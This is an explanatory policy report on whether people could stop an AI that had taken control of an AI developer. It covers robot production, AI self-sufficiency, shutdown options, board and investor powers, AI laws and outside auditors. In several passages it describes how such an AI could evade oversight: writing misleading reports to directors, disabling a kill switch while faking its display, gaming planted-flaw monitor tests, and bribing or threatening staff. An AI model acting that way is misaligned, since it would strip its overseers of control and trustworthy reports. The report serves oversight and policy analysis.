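Even the number of humanoid robots shipped is uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two worldwide estimates for the first half of the year, 19,100 and 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for China alone. The head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000, or 97% of the world total (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). Some of these robots are working on trial factory lines. If China's share is close to that, an AI in control of an American developer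 would have to buy most of its humanoid robots from a rival state.

At the third quarter's rate, the world ships about 5,300 humanoids a month. Reaching a million a month would take between seven and eight doublings. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, found that humanoid production had been doubling every six months. If that continued, production would reach a million a month in 2030, not long after the date in *AI 2027*. But they warn against relying on this trend, since production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

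In their own forecast of what could limit production, they assume that robots become very useful at the end of 2027 and that funding is unlimited. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. A factory takes six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West, though Western companies could convert car plants in six to ten months. Making 10 million robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. An AI would therefore need more human workers at first.

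The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement at a joint. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 of them, so even if every suitable reducer went into humanoids, there would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Output could grow a lot, since reducers are much easier to make than chips. Denain and Rivière's forecast also leaves out robots that build robots and assumes that ordinary human managers are in charge. Both choices would make it too slow for the world of *AI 2027*, where a superintelligence designs the robots and directs the workers.

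Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, is far more optimistic. He thinks the world could make a billion humanoids a year within five years by converting existing industry, especially car factories, and that the price of each might fall from $100,000 to under $10,000. Car factories already use about enough material, since the world makes around 90 million cars a year and a car weighs perhaps 20 times as much as a humanoid. But a billion robots a year would also need 2,000 times the current supply of reducers.

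Robots also break down. Lee thinks people underestimate this problem, since a human body can work for decades while a robot may need a new elbow motor after a week. Ten million robots that each broke down once a week would need about 1.4 million repairs a day. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. If she is right, better AI could quite suddenly make existing robots far more useful, but they would still need repairs.

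### What self-sufficiency would require

By Cotra's test, AI systems would be self-sufficient if they could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely even "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". Their robots would have to maintain the power stations and data centres from the first day. They would then have to mine very pure quartz, make silicon wafers, print chips on them and build new sites to hold the chips. They would also have to find new materials when the old ones ran short, and protect the whole system from hazards such as solar storms.

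The robots would have to be in place before the people were gone, because even an AI that could in principle run every power plant might not have time to build the robots afterwards. Cotra doesn't expect this requirement to cause much delay, because she thinks AI companies and their suppliers would automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to.

In January 2026 she thought AI might pass her test within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. He once wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company he visited was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere, even though they had needed no major technological breakthrough.

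Experience with robots so far favours Lee. But people did nearly all the engineering in that period, and Cotra expects AI to do much of it from now on. She also thinks AI might skip ordinary robots and develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee suspects this would take decades. They disagree mainly about how far intelligence can replace slow physical experiments, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

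Some people think a much smaller start would be enough. After a disaster that killed everyone, a single capable AI with a solar panel and two robots could scavenge chips from houses and data centres, build more robots from spare parts and take as long as it needed to work out how to make new chips. It could use slow, simple chipmaking machines that no company would find profitable. But the two robots would have to be able to repair each other with whatever they found, and no robot in 2026 is close to that. The AI would also be very weak for years, so any human survivors could stop it.

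The number of people an AI still needs is more useful to know than the date when it will need nobody. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI could perhaps find enough people to bribe, threaten or persuade. Lee doubts that it could fall that far before the last step of automation, because robots might do 99% of a job and still need a person on site for the rest, for example at a particular mine in Chile. To fall from 30 million to 3,000 within ten years, the number would have to halve every nine months.

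### Could people still switch it off?

An AI can need people without being easy for them to shut down. A remote data centre with its own turbines and armed guards might employ hundreds of people and still be very hard to close. Conversely, a fully automated site in Ohio might need nobody to run it, but the police could quickly cut its power. If a data centre ran a country's hospitals and payments, ministers might not dare to switch it off, even if doing so were technically easy.

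Switching off one known site is technically simple, because staff can disconnect the building by hand even if the AI controls the software. But an AI that controlled the developer might anticipate the order and could move its work to another provider. To stop it, people would have to shut down all its sites at about the same time and keep them shut down, because the model weights would still be stored there when the power came back.

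Shutting down the data centres would be much harder once many people relied on them. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, even though engineers started repairs within hours. The Pentagon's trouble replacing Claude was a milder case of the same problem. Officials who only suspected that something was wrong with an AI might well prefer to withdraw it slowly, which would give it time to react.

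In the scenario *AI 2027*, officials agree in August 2027 on an emergency system for shutting down data centres where they detect anything suspicious, but by December they trust and depend on the AI too much to use the system.

Shutting down an AI would take the most drastic measures if copies of it had already spread around the world. In a paper for the research organisation RAND in November 2025, Vermeer looked at three ways the United States could respond alone and at short notice. The country could explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics, try to shut down the global internet, or release specialised AI to hunt the rogue copies. None would be sure to work, and all could do serious damage to everyone else.

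*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which players practised the decision as senior American officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Officials facing an AI still confined to its developer's data centres would have much milder options, but would have to use them before copies got out.

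## Could owners, boards, investors or regulators stop it?

While an AI is confined to its developer's data centres, people can switch it off without drastic measures. But whoever gives the order needs the legal right to do so, a reason to suspect the AI and enough time to act. The company's directors probably come closest to having all three.

| Who | What they may lawfully do | What they normally see | How fast they could act |
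|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Dismiss the chief executive, order a shutdown | Papers from managers, plus any records they ask for | Hours |
| Controlling shareholder | Replace the directors | Whatever managers tell them | Days |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, OpenAI Foundation | Choose directors | Company briefings | Days to weeks |
| Other shareholders | Vote, sue, sell | Public filings | Seconds to sell, months to vote or sue |
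| Lenders | Refuse new loans, demand repayment after a default | Financial reports | Weeks |
| Courts | Order the company to stop something unlawful | Evidence that the parties bring | A day in an emergency, otherwise months |
| California and New York | Seek fines | Summaries and incident reports | Months |
| European Commission | Demand information, impose fines, restrict a model's sale in the EU | Company documents and answers to its questions | Months |

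### Directors and owners

A majority of the directors can dismiss the chief executive and tell staff to shut down all of the company's AI agents. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and OpenAI, also lets each director inspect the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to a director's duties. But most directors have other jobs and learn about the company mainly from reports its managers prepare. In an AI-controlled developer, the AI would write those reports. A director who wanted to check them would need help from someone who could read the raw logs, and the obvious people to ask would be employees who rely on the same AI.

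Some developers also have shareholders who can replace the board. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and holds a majority of its votes. At Google, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority, but neither is chief executive. Meta's shareholders would therefore be unlikely to stop an AI that had Zuckerberg's complete trust. An AI trusted by all of Google's managers could still lose control of the company if Page and Brin became suspicious.

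Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have the right to choose a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they have less reason than an investor to keep quiet about a problem. However, they can only act indirectly, by appointing directors who would then have to overrule the managers, and they see less of the company's work than the directors do. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

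### OpenAI's board against its staff

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it failed to keep him out. At the time, a nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors had no seats on it, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making AI benefit humanity. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

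By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. One was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. A law firm later concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

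The episode suggests that directors can't easily shut down something that staff and investors badly want to keep. Employees might well resist an order to switch off their agents if the agents do most of their work and their shares would collapse without them. But the board in 2023 never explained itself. Directors who could show the staff that agents had been stealing passwords would have a much better chance of shutting them down.

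The staff won largely because OpenAI would have been worth little without them. As agents take over more of the work, threats to resign will be less effective, whether employees want to protect the AI or stop it. The directors had the advantage of surprise in 2023, but they would probably lose it against an AI that could read the company's email.

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after long discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The directors of such a company must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then owned about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft, but it appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop the release of a model.

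This gives the Foundation clear authority over safety, but nearly the same people sat on both boards at the start, so the Foundation was hardly an independent check. The change also removed the cap on investors' profits. It did not make the company less dependent on its staff, so a board that dismissed the chief executive without explanation might well lose again.

### What investors find out

Anthropic must disclose more to the public than OpenAI because its shares trade on a stock exchange. It must publish accounts every quarter and have them audited every year. It must also announce certain events within four business days, including a director's departure and any computer intrusion it considers important to investors. The chief executive and the head of finance personally certify the accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.

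These rules make companies disclose a lot about their finances but very little about their AI. Anthropic doesn't have to tell investors how many agents it runs, what its unreleased models can do or how often its agents break their rules. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company said misleading. So a company that says its agents are under control takes a bigger legal risk than one that doesn't mention them. A small rogue deployment might cost a few million dollars, which few investors in a $1.5 trillion company would consider important.

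If investors found out that an AI had taken control, they would sell within seconds. The company would then find it hard to raise money or pay its staff in shares, and its lenders could refuse new loans. But the chips would keep running as long as the company could pay its bills.

A court could order the company to stop. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary order without hearing the other side, and it can last up to 14 days. But somebody has to bring the case, show a legal right to sue and produce evidence. A shareholder who suspects wrongdoing can demand company records under Delaware law, but if the company refuses, getting them usually takes months.

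### The law as it stands

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. Kwon and Casper explain that developers must also send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

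That is very close to the case of an AI-controlled developer, but the company can report it only if its staff know about it. Fifteen days is also long compared with the attack on Hugging Face, where agents took over parts of its systems in less than 13 hours. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes, and it doesn't let California halt a model.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report most incidents. It also requires large developers to register with the state, so officials will at least know which companies to watch. Neither state has a way to verify what a developer tells it. Both laws require a developer to review the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois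 as the third state with a law of this kind.

The European Union has stronger powers, but they cover a smaller part of the problem. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The Commission has no authority to shut down a data centre in the United States.

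The EU's code of practice sets out how developers can comply with these rules. Developers that sign it promise to assess risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if the model never goes on sale. Meta declined to sign. Kwon and Casper note that detailed reports on what a model can do are due only when the developer puts it on the market. For a model used only inside the company, European officials would mostly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. Kwon and Casper think the rules probably cover internal use within the EU, but most leading developers do their main research in the United States.

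The US government relies partly on promises. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a White House accord that *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. By the end of January they are also supposed to set standards for their internal controls and create independent committees to review their compliance with the accord. According to IT之家, nobody has yet fully defined the "key areas" that the controls should monitor.

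The government can also act quickly without a new law. When it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June, some customers abroad lost access overnight. But that order concerned models the government already knew about.

### Bills that would let the government halt a model

Congress is considering several bills that would go further. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

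| Bill | Internal deployment | Power to halt a model | Who would check the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Covered by emergency orders in the July version | Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Main requirement is a licence before release | Government can refuse the licence or block a dangerous model | Independent verification organisations |
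| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Covered: tests come before internal use | Secretary of Commerce, almost as soon as the law passes | Government evaluators inside the company |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably covered, since the duty depends on how powerful a system is | Secretary of Homeland Security, in certain emergencies | Mainly the developer, which must maintain the switch |

A licence for release would do little about an AI that works inside the company, because the company might never apply to release it. Kwon and Casper found a similar gap in an earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would let officials ask for a developer's code and model weights, but it could block only models that leave the company. A company could use a very capable model internally for years before officials knew to ask about it.

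The FRONTIER Act deals with this more directly. Under the July version, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The Secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, after a preliminary determination. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, which still sets no binding federal safety standards. OpenAI supports the measure, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

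With a patient AI, the word "imminent" causes the same problem here as in the bill Anthropic circulated in October. The SAFE AI Act depends less on proving an emergency, because evaluators would test each model before the company used it. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research, since officials could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Such a ban could prevent an AI from gaining control of a developer.

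But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. Given how quickly Anthropic has been handing research over to agents, an AI-controlled developer might exist before the evaluators arrived. The emergency power would start almost at once, but for the first 18 months officials would have to use it without inspectors of their own.

A legal duty to have a kill switch would be useful if people test the switch and keep it out of the AI's control. An AI that ran the developer's computers could disable a software-only switch and leave the display showing that the switch still worked. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises such proposals for leaving unclear what evidence would justify a shutdown.

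None of these bills is law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect any of the AI bills then before them to advance. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and must be reintroduced. The SAFE AI Act at least has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, alongside two Democrats.

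### Who checks the company's reports?

Most of the people in these tables depend on what the developer tells them. An AI in control of the developer would help write the developer's risk assessments and its quarterly summaries for California. It could mislead readers without lying often, for example by leaving out an unfavorable test result or describing a serious incident as a minor fault.

Outside assessors are supposed to catch this, but so far they have worked on terms that the companies accepted voluntarily. METR has been unusually open about the terms of its four-company study of rogue deployments. Until a company approved the non-public information that METR would use, it could withdraw without the public finding out. Companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its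 conclusions about risk. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

METR also gained some independence. The companies received a draft a week before publication but, unlike some companies under earlier arrangements, had no right to approve the report. Still, METR says it did not design the study to provide "robust accountability". One reader commented that the evaluator needs its relationship with the company more than the company does.

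Assessors sometimes criticise a company in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk. For an earlier assessment, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers saw drafts with and without the redactions, so they could judge whether the company was hiding anything important. But they had to take many of its answers on trust, and their methods would not have worked against a developer that was trying to deceive them.

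This is a serious weakness if an AI controls the developer. METR's reviewers could find a bad argument in a report by reading it, but they would have had much more trouble detecting false data behind a good argument.

Pistillo and colleagues want the government to set a minimum standard for what developers disclose about handing work over to AI, and they want outsiders to check the disclosures. They doubt voluntary arrangements will be enough. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed was going to include a check of how much compute went to safety, but the check was dropped partway through.

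One proposal is for developers to plant deliberate flaws in their agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden weakness, and report how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Developers would also list the decisions they reserve for people and plant bad proposals to see how often people reject them, which would help show whether the people who approve an AI's plans are really making the decisions.

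Planting flaws to test whether monitors catch them gives a result that is harder to explain away than a written report, because the monitors either find each flaw or miss it. But an AI that knew which flaws were planted could make sure the monitors caught those and missed the real ones. An outsider would therefore have to choose the flaws and keep any record of them off the company's computers.

Pistillo and colleagues also propose measuring how long people take to deal with an alarm. In one case at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A bigger incident could overwhelm the reviewers. Anthropic's staff read about 50 flagged transcripts a week, so 5,000 flags would take nearly two years at that rate. They would presumably read faster in an emergency, but agents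 can do a lot in a few hours.

### How many people would the AI have to fool?

Outsiders can learn that something is wrong from people who work with the company as well as from its reports. An AI that wanted to keep control would have to deceive directors, auditors, safety staff, evaluators and thousands of other employees for as long as its plan took. For outsiders to find out, only one of these people has to become suspicious and find someone who will listen.

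If 50 people at a developer each have an independent 5% chance of noticing and reporting the problem, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But if all 50 rely on the same monitoring software and would notice the problem only if the software showed it, the chance could be as low as 5%. In that case, adding more people would help much less than giving some of them a different source of information.

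Employees who speak out can lose a lot of money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. *Vox* reported on these agreements that May, and within about a week OpenAI said it would not enforce them. SB 53 now protects staff whose job is to manage critical safety risks, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns. Other staff get less protection, and the New York law has no equivalent. Staff also could not rely on an anonymous reporting system to report an AI that ran the computers hosting it.

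Rival developers have the skill to notice trouble because they hire one another's researchers, and they have a motive because a scandal at one would send customers to the others. Journalists have already found things that companies did not announce, including several attempts by OpenAI's agents to break into government and university websites. Neither group can order a shutdown, but a published story can reach directors, judges and ministers on the same day. OpenAI's board might have done better in 2023 if the public had seen its evidence.

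Government evaluators who work inside the company could have both direct access and a quick route to someone who can act. Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. His bill, however, relies on independent organisations rather than government staff. Kwon and Casper point out that nuclear power stations already have resident government inspectors.

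However, regulators who work on site can still fail to stop misconduct. Federal bank examiners worked inside Wells Fargo for years while its staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2010 the examiners learned of about 700 internal complaints about sales practices but did not follow them up properly. The *Los Angeles Times* exposed the sales pressure on staff in 2013, and regulators did not fine the bank until 2016.

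The examiners at Wells Fargo didn't pursue the evidence they had, but evaluators at an AI-controlled developer might never see any if they looked for it with the developer's own software. They would need computers and models from elsewhere, and could also compare the cloud provider's records with the developer's logs. Under the SAFE AI Act, they could then report any discrepancy to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have the power to halt the model.
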